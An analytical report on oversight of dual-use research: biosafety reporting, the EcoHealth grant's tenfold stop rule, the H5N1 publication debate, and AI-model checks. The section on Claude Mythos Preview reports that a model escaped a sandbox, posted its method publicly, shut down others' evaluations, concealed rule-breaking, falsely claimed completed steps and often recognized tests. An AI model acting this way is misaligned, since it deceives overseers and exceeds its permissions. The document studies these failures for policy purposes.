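In 2014 Rappert wrote that oversight was slow to learn from experience partly because it lacked systematic data, and thought the reporting rules in the 2012 policy might help. Under those rules, health agencies regularly tell the White House how many of their projects use any of the 15 listed agents, how many could have any of the seven listed effects, and how many count as dual-use research of concern. GAO found that the agencies do not publish these figures.

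NIH officials told GAO during its audit that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. Many of these last several years, so the annual figures overlap. According to the audit, the Food and Drug Administration had never turned down a project on pathogens because of the risks of the research. Outsiders can't tell whether reviewers intervened in many of NIH's projects or almost none, because they don't know how many the reviewers judged to be of concern or what the reviewers changed.

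In January 2026 GAO recommended that the department publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risks and the number of higher-risk projects. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. As of December 2025 it had not acted on GAO's 2023 recommendations, including a recommendation to set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". The national review body created by the July 2026 policy must report publicly every year, which may provide better figures.

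In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no illness, outbreak or pandemic that had definitely resulted from research of this kind, and seven of the eight experts it interviewed knew of none. The eighth was convinced that such research had caused COVID-19, whose origin remains in dispute. The absence of a confirmed disaster is only weak evidence that reviewers are good at recognizing risky projects. If each risky project has only a small chance of causing an accident, reviewers could miss many of them for years before anything went wrong.

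### Who notices what at different institutions

Gillum and colleagues sent their survey to 1,096 people, and 541 answered at least part of it. Excluding the 21 who worked abroad left 520. Many of these respondents skipped questions, so the totals below vary.

Respondents at government institutions were the most likely to say that their workplace did dual-use research of concern. Of these, 28 of 54 (52%) said so, compared with 38% at academic institutions and 5 of 29 (17%) at commercial ones. By ownership, the figures were 43% at public institutions, 27% at private non-profit ones and 18% at private for-profit ones. Some of this variation must reflect differences in the work, because government laboratories handle many of the most dangerous pathogens. Commercial firms that took no federal money also had less reason to apply the definition of such research.

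Institutions with more biosafety and biosecurity staff were much more likely to report such research, and tended to have better channels for reporting violations, such as anonymous hotlines. Laboratories doing risky work may hire more safety staff, or more staff may notice more risky work, and large universities would tend to have more of both anyway. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. This matters because 68 respondents were the only biosafety or biosecurity practitioner at their institution, and another 19 said their institution had none. If extra staff do reveal more risky work, an institution with one safety officer is more likely to miss it than one with five, so its report of having none is less reliable.

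Even the professionals had limited time to work on preventing misuse. Of the 295 who described how they divided their work, 205 spent about three-quarters or more of their time on biosafety, which is mainly about accidents. Only 17 spent that much on biosecurity. Fifty respondents did not know whether their workplace did research covered by the dual-use policy, even though the policy had applied to institutions for almost nine years.

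Some institutions review more than the rules require. About 52% of academic respondents said their institution reviewed experiments outside the scope of the federal policy, compared with 28% of commercial respondents. Such reviews could catch a mousepox experiment, even though the virus was not on the federal list. But they depend on local enthusiasm, and no national count includes them.

### Screening papers with a language model

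Software could avoid some of these problems, because it can read everything and has no stake in the answer. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on 52,713 preprints (papers shared before peer review) posted to the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025.

The team first searched titles and abstracts for keywords, including the names of dangerous agents on official lists. This left 2,361 preprints, or 4.5% of those searched. They then gave the 1,000 most recent to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered the effects that make research "of concern", three covered pandemic pathogens, and five, which the team devised, covered technical details that could help someone misuse an agent. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time,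 and the team flagged a paper if its average on any criterion was at least 3.

The model flagged 232 of the 1,000. Of these, 114 met at least one of the nine criteria for research of concern, 142 met one for pandemic pathogens and 53 met one for sensitive detail, with some papers in more than one group. At the same rate, about 550 of all 2,361 would have qualified, or 1% of the whole collection. That is nearly 30 times the rate at which Nature's publisher flagged submissions.

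This is not a count of dangerous papers that were missed. One of the pandemic criteria is only whether the research involves a pathogen that could spread widely, so an ordinary vaccine study could score highly on it. The team's instructions also included a worked example that gave a comparison of existing bird flu strains a 3 for "enhancement", enough to be flagged, because the comparison implied that the virus could adapt. The 2017 American policy did not count naturally circulating viruses as enhanced. A model that followed this example would flag a lot of routine surveillance.

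Sharma and colleagues checked that the scores were not arbitrary by running the system on 500 bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had excluded and 500 random papers from a server that mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The average scores were 0.020 and 0.001, compared with 1.162 for the 1,000 keyword-selected papers. So the model can tell research on dangerous pathogens from other research, but a keyword search can do that too, and it is harder to tell a dangerous pathogen study from a safe one.

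The number of papers that look alarming depends heavily on which model scores them. When the team gave the same 1,000 papers to another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, the average score was only 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. On a standard measure of consistency, 1 means perfect agreement between runs and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, on only 8 of the 17 criteria, and it reached 0.80, the level for firm conclusions, on none. Newer models would probably be more consistent, but their scores could still be wrong, and the team had no large set of expert judgements to compare the scores with.

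The keyword search is the part more likely to miss surprises. Its list of agents includes smallpox, monkeypox, sheep pox and goat pox, but not mousepox. The 2001 paper would probably have been excluded before reaching the model, unless its abstract contained another term on the list. The 500 excluded preprints are only limited evidence that the search misses little. Even if the model had flagged none of them, as many as about 300 of the roughly 50,000 excluded papers (0.6%) could have deserved a flag.

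A better version would skip the keywords, read whole papers and have specialists judge a random sample of what the model passed as well as what it flagged. Sharma and colleagues plan to do some of this, including using full texts and comparing the model with experts. In the meantime, they suggest that biosafety committees use such tools to decide which submissions an expert should read first. That seems sensible because a false alarm would only take up some of an expert's time and wouldn't block anyone's work.

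### The record in AI

AI research has a shorter history of review. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms, and had ethics reviewers examine papers that raised concerns. The next year it replaced the required statement with a checklist. Stanford's panel asked for changes to AI grant proposals far more often than biology reviewers flagged anything, mainly because it considered every kind of harm to society, not just dangerous capabilities.

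The most detailed figures on dual use come from computer security. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, an audit by Happe and Cito (2025, updated 2026), examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was an AI agent that carries out cyberattacks by itself. Researchers built these agents for penetration testing, in which the owner of a system pays someone to try to break into it. Anyone who obtains one can also use it against a system whose owner has not agreed.

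Of the papers, 57% acknowledged that others could misuse the work. Only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code, telling a vendor about a flaw or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The share rises to 33% if general security advice counts.

Only 57% of these papers on automated hacking mention misuse, which is striking because the danger is their subject. In biology, by contrast, a reviewer may have to imagine how a mouse contraceptive could lead to a weapon. Some authors may have thought the danger of hacking too obvious to mention, but papers whose dangerous result is a side effect will probably mention misuse even less often.

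Recognizing the danger seemed to prompt some action, but not much. Of the papers that acknowledged possible misuse, 52% offered at least general defensive advice, compared with 9% of the others. Concrete countermeasures appeared in 23% and 4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a sample. Awareness did not stop researchers from releasing their tools. Of the papers that published code or prompts, 70% acknowledged possible misuse, compared with 44% of the rest.

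Researchers took much more care over safety in their own laboratories. In 91% of the papers, they described measures to keep the agent from causing damage during the experiment, such as running it in an isolated environment. Those measures don't protect anyone once someone else has a copy of the agent. In 17% of the papers, the researchers got around a language model's safeguards, and none of them reported telling the company that made the model. Biology has the same division between biosafety and biosecurity, and Gillum's respondents also spent most of their time on accidents.

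The audit covers what researchers wrote, and some may have taken precautions they did not mention. To test how far this could change the result, Happe and Cito counted every unreleased tool as a deliberate precaution and every protected laboratory as a sign that the authors had recognized the danger. Under these generous assumptions, recognition rose to 96% and countermeasures to 70%, which narrowed the gap a great deal but did not close it. One of the two researchers did the original coding, with two language models as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

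Peer review made no visible difference on most measures. The 35 papers from an index of published work did no better than the 19, mostly preprints, found through citations. This may change, since six major security conferences had ethics requirements for 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that ignored them. Most of the 54 papers were written before those rules. But Happe and Cito expect authors to satisfy many of the requirements by describing possible harms without doing anything about them. They see the same problem in the findings of Ashurst and colleagues' earlier audit of NeurIPS impact statements. They propose that conferences ask authors what they did to prevent misuse and which risks remain.

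Only two of the 54 papers point out that better language models would make the tool they describe more dangerous. These agents get most of their skill from the model they run on, and a user can often replace it with a newer one. A reviewer who tried an agent in 2024 and found it clumsy would have been right at the time, but the same code could be far more capable with a model from 2026. No journal or conference would normally review it again.

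## Noticing and reporting a surprise while the work is under way

Once a funder has approved a project, the people doing the work are usually the only ones who can notice that it has produced something dangerous. They may also want to carry on, because surprising results are often interesting. Under a stop rule, the funder and the researchers agree before the work begins on a measurable result at which the researchers must stop and tell the funder. This takes part of the decision about whether to continue away from the researchers.

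Nobody has to predict whether that result will occur. In 2014 Scientists for Science, a group that included the leaders of both H5N1 bird flu projects, argued that the risks and benefits of pathogen research are hard to assess accurately because its results are often unanticipated. According to Epstein, the group was replying to scientists who wanted to curtail such work. The difficulty of anticipating results is also a good reason to decide in advance when to stop.

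### The tenfold limit in the Wuhan grant

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, put a stop rule into a coronavirus research grant. It had awarded the grant in May 2014 to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study how bat coronaviruses might come to infect people. The Wuhan Institute of Virology did part of the work under the grant. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In May 2016 NIAID asked EcoHealth whether its plans fell under the pause.

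EcoHealth replied that it wanted to combine parts of MERS-like viruses to learn where MERS had come from, and that the hybrids were very unlikely to cause disease. It offered to stop work on any hybrid that grew much better than expected, or that grew more efficiently in cells from human airways. NIAID decided that the pause did not apply, and made the first half of the offer a condition of the grant. The limit was "1 log", which means a factor of ten:

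log₁₀(growth of the modified virus ÷ growth of the original) > 1

The condition changed over the life of the grant. The US health department (HHS) quotes the successive versions in its *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which gives its reasons for barring EcoHealth from federal funds.

| Document | Compared with | Duty if the modified virus exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIAID letter of July 2016 and revised award notice of that November | The parent strain | Stop all experiments with the virus and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
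| Award notice of May 2017 | Condition left out by mistake | None stated |
| Award notice of June 2018 | "Wild type" (natural) strains | Notify NIAID immediately; further work might need the health department's review |

The grant therefore required a halt in 2016, but by its fifth year the award notice asked only for immediate notification.

### What the laboratory measured, and when NIH heard

The disputed result appears in EcoHealth's report on that fifth year, which ran from June 2018 to May 2019. The Wuhan laboratory had infected mice with several coronaviruses. NIH concluded that a modified virus had grown more than the limit allowed, and noted that some of the modified viruses had also killed substantially more mice.

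The report was due by the end of September 2019, but EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021, eleven days after NIH asked for it. NIH's rules required it to follow up on a late report within 30 days. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit of the grants, found no sign that NIH had done so for almost two years.

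EcoHealth told the auditors that NIH's online system had locked it out in July 2019. According to HHS, NIH's login records showed no lockout, and EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days over the next two years. Peter Daszak, then EcoHealth's president, gave a simpler explanation in an October 2021 email, saying that EcoHealth had assumed it no longer needed to file the report because NIH had renewed the grant.

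EcoHealth also disputed what the experiment showed. The laboratory had counted copies of the virus's genome, and those counts include dead and incomplete viruses. EcoHealth argued that virologists normally measure growth by the amount of infectious virus, which the laboratory had not measured. The difference between the viruses had also disappeared by the end of the experiment, which used few mice.

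The first of these objections could matter a great deal. Suppose a modified virus produces 20 times as many genome copies as the original, but only one copy in 1,000 is infectious, compared with one in 100 for the original. It then produces only twice as much infectious virus, which is well within the limit by that measure. NIAID's condition referred to "virus growth" without specifying a measure. But a researcher who is unsure which measure counts can ask the funder, and the condition was meant to let NIAID take part in that judgement.

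EcoHealth also argued in its defence that it had already reported the same experiment in April 2018, in its fourth-year report. NIH's experts thought the two reports more likely than not described different experiments, and in November 2021 NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth had no copies, so it forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute, but it never received the notebooks. It blamed political tension between the US and Chinese governments, and pointed out that NIH had ordered it 18 months earlier to stop funding the institute.

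EcoHealth and NIH disagree about whether NIH received the result in the spring of 2018 or in August 2021. If EcoHealth is right, NIH raised no question about the result in 2018, during a year in which its own award notice had omitted the condition. Even on EcoHealth's account, the only notice was an entry in an annual report. The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that this was not immediate notification, but also found that NIH had never defined the process or the deadline. EcoHealth said that the award notice did not contain the words "immediately notify", which is true of the 2016 version but not of the June 2018 version.

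The auditors took no position on the science, but Democratic staff of a House subcommittee on the pandemic concluded that the results in both annual reports arguably exceeded the limit. NIH told the auditors it did not believe either experiment was associated with the COVID-19 virus or the pandemic. In September 2023 the health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five. Its reasons for barring EcoHealth included the missed notification, the late report, the missing records and the claim about the lockout.

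The condition also covered only growth, a weakness that would have remained even if everyone had followed it. A hybrid that killed many more mice or became better at infecting human airway cells, without growing any faster, would have stayed within the limit. EcoHealth had proposed airway cell infection as a sign to stop, but NIAID left it out. A numerical limit makes a stop rule easier to enforce, but it also focuses people on the one danger it measures.

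### From "immediately" to 24 hours

The PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on 29 December 2022, addresses unexpected research results (Sekar, 2023, *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*). The relevant passage, now in the US Code (*Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*), requires regular monitoring of funded projects, including the work of partners such as the Wuhan institute. If a project that nobody thought needed special review has "unanticipated results" related to enhanced pandemic pathogens, the government's policy must ensure that the research is "identified and appropriately reviewed". The clause sets no deadline and does not specify who should identify the research.

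The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy requires investigators to keep checking their work against its definitions for as long as the project runs. If a project that has not been sent for outside review starts to look like potential dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator should halt it, analyse the risks with the institution's review committee and inform the funder. If any project, whether or not it has had outside review, may have become actual dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must halt it at once and notify the funder, the committee and the institution's designated contact within 24 hours.

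The deadline is clearly better than a word that NIH had never defined. The threshold is also suitably low, because the investigator must act when the research "may" meet the definition. In the mousepox work, the deadline would probably have run from the first deaths.

But unlike the tenfold limit, the policy doesn't specify how much more harmful a microbe must become, or how many animals must die, before an investigator has to call. Two careful scientists could look at the same six dead mice and disagree about whether the 24 hours had begun. Funders could reduce this problem by writing project-specific limits into grants alongside the general duty. Such limits would fit naturally in the plans that risky projects must already produce, but an ordinary project like a mouse contraceptive would have no such plan.

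### Do penalties encourage reporting?

The policy's penalties, which include up to five years without federal life-science funding, also apply to an investigator who fails to "recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous research. Because the rule covers failure to recognize, not noticing the danger is no defence. If the rule punished only concealment, researchers would have an incentive not to look too closely.

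The threat of losing funding works only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Suppose halting would set a laboratory back six months, and it would lose five years of funding if anybody discovered an unreported result. A purely selfish investigator would report only if the chance of discovery were above 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%. The chance may well be higher than that for a result in a published paper, but it is probably close to zero for an odd reading that nobody followed up, because the evidence comes from following it up. The threat is therefore weakest while the danger is still uncertain, which is when a halt would do the most good.

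The United States has already tried a legal duty to report, backed by penalties, in biology. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a bacterium on the government's list of dangerous agents. The law required the university to report the infection, but it did so only in 2007, after a watchdog group had asked for its records. The government suspended the university's research on listed agents, and the university later paid $1 million. GAO concluded that regulators should look for what stops laboratories from reporting, so that other laboratories can learn from their mistakes.

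Aviation has gone further in removing those barriers. American pilots can report their errors confidentially to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the information. If a violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who files within ten days. NASA runs the scheme because pilots were reluctant to confess to the regulator, which could take away their licences.

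Denmark changed its law in 2001 to make aviation reporting compulsory, confidential and largely free of punishment. In the first year, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from 15 to 980. Reports of aircraft that came too close to each other, a fairer comparison, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. Amy Edmondson, who studied drug errors in eight hospital units in the 1990s, similarly found that units whose staff felt able to discuss mistakes reported more of them. A low count could therefore mean that staff are afraid to report mistakes.

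Pilots and nurses make many small errors, while an accidental pandemic pathogen would be extremely rare, so their reporting systems are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that punishing concealment works best alongside protection for people who report promptly. The 2026 policy penalizes failure to report but doesn't promise that an investigator who stops work and calls within 24 hours will keep her funding, and she would be reporting research that the government is forbidden to fund. Agencies could add that promise to the guidance they still have to issue to institutions, at least for results that a competent person had no reason to expect.

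### The checks on an AI model

An AI developer can look for surprises at several points. Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it did this for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skill came largely from getting better at programming.

Developers train a model partly on automatically scored practice tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. Before training, Anthropic searched for such tasks and fixed many, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the company missed some and trained the model on them. During training, the company monitored the model's behaviour and ran capability evaluations on several saved versions, known as snapshots. Specialists wrote up the results, colleagues commented, and a designated safety officer judged what the results meant for the company's overall assessment of risk.

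That last step differs from a stop rule. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy centred on whether a model had crossed a fixed threshold. The company must still address its thresholds, but since February 2026 the policy has put more weight on an overall judgement. Anthropic says the model had reached the top of many tests with objective scores, so the company had to rely on trends and its staff's impressions. It also says it withheld Mythos Preview from general release although the policy did not require it to.

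### Twenty-four hours before internal use

With earlier models, Anthropic's staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview had improved so much that the company worried it might damage internal systems. For 24 hours, it therefore let only a small group use the first version as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.

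During those hours a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers to see how the model would respond, and checked whether it was hiding its abilities on tests of dangerous skills. Security specialists tried to get it to steal cryptographic keys and its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, but it refused. The team found no sign that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals, though it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation and lifted the block.

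The review focused more on how the model behaved than on what it could do. Anthropic concedes that the review still missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in later monitored use. In one test, a researcher asked an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message, and learned that it had succeeded from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In another case, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations as well. A few times it broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

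Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all in early versions, and changed the training in response. It gives several reasons why the review missed them. The automated tests could not realistically simulate very long working sessions. Keeping the group small made the review safer but reduced the variety of tasks. The 24-hour limit also encouraged testers to focus on the most obvious failures.

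A longer review probably would not have solved the problem. Anthropic found attempts at concealment in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Testers need about 300,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 interactions, and about three million if it occurs once in a million. Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts in its whole assessment of the model's behaviour. Well-designed tests can provoke a rare behaviour more often than ordinary use does, but only if the designers know roughly what they are looking for.

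Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. They want developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use, prepare for incidents and renew permission regularly. The record of Mythos Preview supports them. But by the time monitoring finds a problem, the model has already acted. When Mythos Preview shut down other people's evaluations, it caused annoyance. A model connected to a hospital or a power station could do much more harm the first time it misbehaved.

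### Why a test can understate an ability

Monitoring shows what a model does, but a model may have a dangerous ability that it doesn't use until someone asks for it. To find the ability before then, testers have to prompt the model to use it, and a low score can have several explanations other than the model lacking the ability.

The model may have refused to try, or lacked the right tools or instructions. For its automated tests of help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic therefore also used a version of the model without safeguards, gave it tools, rewrote instructions that had failed, and reported the highest score from any snapshot. Slower studies, in which experts or volunteers worked with the model for long periods, had to use an early snapshot. Its automated tests led Anthropic to believe this snapshot was about as capable as the final model. That is reasonable, but snapshots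 can differ a good deal. The AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over a simulated network twice as often as the first.

Researchers can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An attacker who made a thousand attempts with the same model would succeed about 200 times.

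Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model had considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, often without mentioning it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that test results are therefore a weaker basis for policy than many current rules assume. Anthropic thought the rate was low enough that the tests, together with its other evidence, gave a reasonably full picture of the model's behaviour. Both positions are defensible for this model, but Anthropic's will be harder to defend if the rate rises in later models.

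Better technique can fix many of these problems, but nobody can write a test for a danger they haven't imagined. People who use the model for varied, ordinary work probably have the best chance of catching such a danger, as long as they have somewhere to report anything odd.

For dangers with a name, a developer could still adopt something like the tenfold limit. Whether a model exceeded it would depend on the test, as the results for Mythos Preview show. Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many working exploits for Firefox as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, far above the limit. On the ExploitGym benchmark the ratio was 10.5, just above it. On ExploitBench the earlier model never took full control of its target, so the ratio is undefined. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network, the average number of completed steps rose by less than half. A developer that chose its measure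 after seeing the results could justify almost any decision, so it would need to choose the measure before training and preferably tell somebody outside the company what it was.

### Deadlines, and what counts as an incident

Biologists with federal grants now have a much shorter deadline than AI developers do.

| Rule | What starts the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
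| US life-science policy of July 2026 | Research that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research | 24 hours | The funder and two bodies at the institution |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's emergency services office, or an authority that can respond to the danger |

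The difference in what starts the duty matters more than the difference in hours. California's law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

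A newly discovered ability fits none of these. A developer that found its model could design a pathogen would have no incident to report until somebody came to harm. New York amended its law before it took effect, and its definition now closely follows California's, so the same is very probably true there. Under such a definition, the deaths of the vaccinated mice in Canberra would not have been reportable either.

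The fourth kind comes closest to covering a surprise, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but some of Mythos Preview's attempts to hide that it had broken rules happened during ordinary work. A developer would then have to decide whether those attempts showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic rated the overall risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A lawyer could use that rating to argue either for or against reporting.

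California does receive some information about models' abilities by other routes. Large developers must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and they regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Neither gives the state a prompt warning. A legislature could require developers to notify the state within a few days when a model crosses a threshold in their own safety framework. Such a rule would give developers a reason to set vague thresholds or test less often, so it would also need to set a minimum schedule of tests. A biologist's penalty creates the same problem.

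### Protecting the person who speaks up

The first person to notice a surprise is often junior. In a laboratory it may be the technician who checks the cages, and in an AI company it may be an engineer reading transcripts. The 2026 policy makes the principal investigator responsible for halting the work and reporting the surprise, and institutions must train researchers in the rules every year. The policy does not create a reporting channel for a technician whose investigator disagrees, or mention protection from retaliation.

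Other federal law fills part of the gap. Employers that receive federal grants may not punish staff for telling certain officials, including an inspector general or the agency that oversees the grant, about a substantial and specific danger to public health related to that grant. This protects people's current jobs better than their later careers, since a doctoral student who reports a supervisor may keep her post but lose the recommendation she needs for the next one.

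Reporting concerns at AI companies has been difficult because much of what worries staff is legal. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

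California's law adopts part of this. It protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, even if nobody has been harmed. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

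The protection therefore covers more than the company itself has to report. If a tester at a Californian developer found that a model could help someone start an epidemic, the company might have no incident to declare, but the tester could lawfully tell the attorney general. However, this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer from another team who found the same ability while fixing a bug, or a contractor hired to test the model, would have to rely on more general laws.

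## Deciding what to do once a danger is found

Once someone reports a dangerous result, the people in charge have to decide what to do with the work and anything it has produced. They have five main options, which they can combine.

| Choice | Best reason for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the work | Avoids accidents and anything worse that further work might produce | Leaves what the team has already made or learned |
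| Change the project | The team can pursue its original aim more safely | A safer method may not exist |
| Publish in part | Others learn of the danger without the details needed to repeat the work | Experts may work out what is missing |
| Restrict access | People who can use the result for defence get it first | Somebody has to choose them and prevent leaks |
| Publish in full, with a warning | Everyone can check the result and prepare | Nobody can take it back |

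A team can't withdraw a result once it is published, so unclear facts favour holding the result back and deciding later. But waiting can also do harm if the danger could arise in nature, or if other people are about to find the same thing. The botulinum researchers of 2013 had a fairly easy decision because they could withhold one genetic sequence until an antitoxin existed. The scientists and officials who dealt with the bird flu papers of 2011 had no comparable development to wait for.

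### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

In autumn 2011, *Science* was considering a paper by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and *Nature* was considering one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. Each described an altered H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets. The findings mattered to anyone preparing for a pandemic because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The US government asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, what the journals should do.

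The board unanimously advised them to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. Its members explained why in a January 2012 article, reprinted with the official statements on the case in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the potential harm was unusually large and that most of the benefit would come from the basic result. They acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before.

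The plan required a system for sending the missing details to flu laboratories that needed them. In December the government said it was working on one. The government would have had to decide who qualified, who would run the system and how to keep the details secret once laboratories in many countries had them.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They also stopped experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. They defended their work as safe and important, but wanted to give governments and other scientists time to discuss it. They later extended the pause, which lasted a year in all, according to Epstein. The pause prevented further experiments but left open what to do with two finished papers.

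In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security. They preferred full publication, because knowing the mutations could help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also concluded that removing details from the papers would not work, because no system existed for sharing those details and knowledgeable scientists, familiar with the methods, could probably work them out. But they wanted the journals to wait for a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the research to the public.

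Some people at the meeting had been directly involved in the research, and the WHO had asked the group to leave the broader social questions aside. But the group's practical objection is still hard to answer. Withholding the details could also have damaged relations with the countries where H5N1 was circulating. Those countries supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories and expected to share in the benefits.

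### Twelve votes to six

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It heard from the two scientists and received new non-public information, including a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the arguments of both sides.

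The board's 18 members had all read the same manuscript, but they disagreed first about a fact, which was whether Fouchier's mutations produced a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January the members had written that one of the altered viruses remained highly pathogenic. By March the majority had concluded that none of the mutations in either paper seemed to produce a virus with both properties. The minority thought that Fouchier's did, and that his paper would therefore be immediately useful to somebody planning harm.

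They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected that knowing the mutations would help scientists monitor wild viruses and choose vaccines. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, so watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

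The majority said that Fouchier's paper should still leave out any further information that would help somebody make a virus with both properties. It had changed its advice partly because of the need for international cooperation, and the whole board called for a secure way to share sensitive findings. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that the board "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job.

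The reversal therefore isn't good evidence that partial publication is a bad idea. The board had come to see the papers as less dangerous, but its preferred option was also no longer available, and we can't tell from the votes how much each reason mattered. If a secure system had existed in 2011, some of the 12 might have voted to use it.

The US health secretary accepted the new advice in April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier also had to get an export licence from the Dutch government before sending his revised paper to *Science*, which published it in June.

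### Why a journal's decision comes late

By the time the board saw the papers, the altered viruses were in freezers in two countries. The WHO group saw no purpose in destroying them, since they were useful for research. Changing the text of a paper could make the experiments harder for others to repeat, but the laboratories had already risked an accident and the viruses still existed.

The results had also begun to spread. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and by spring 2012 the editors, peer reviewers, board members and WHO's guests had read the manuscripts.

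The law is little help at this stage. A journal can refuse a paper, but it can't stop the scientist from sending it elsewhere or posting it online. The NSABB can only advise. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that the First Amendment strongly limits the US government's power to restrict communication of research it has not funded, and may limit that power even for research it has funded. American export controls don't apply to communication between US citizens inside the country. A government can sometimes delay a paper by requiring a licence, as the Dutch did, but Fouchier got his within weeks.

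The National Academies also found no regular process for journal editors to get advice from government experts on a worrying manuscript, and no policy that journals shared. The *Science* and *Nature* papers did get a full review, because their editors and referees recognized the problem and the US government had paid for the research. Both the Academies' committee and the NSABB wanted scientists and funders to identify worrying research much earlier.

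Early review could have caught the H5N1 work, but it would probably miss a danger nobody expected. If a scientist reports such a danger the day it is found, officials have months to plan before a paper is drafted. Once the paper has gone to a journal, they are left arguing about what to delete.

### When the finding is a working model

Unlike a dangerous paper, a dangerous AI model can help people who couldn't do the work themselves, because it can do much of it for them. But a developer that keeps a model on its own computers can let people use it without giving them a copy. The developer can check who they are, record what they ask and cut them off. Flu researchers had no comparable way to share the missing details in 2012.

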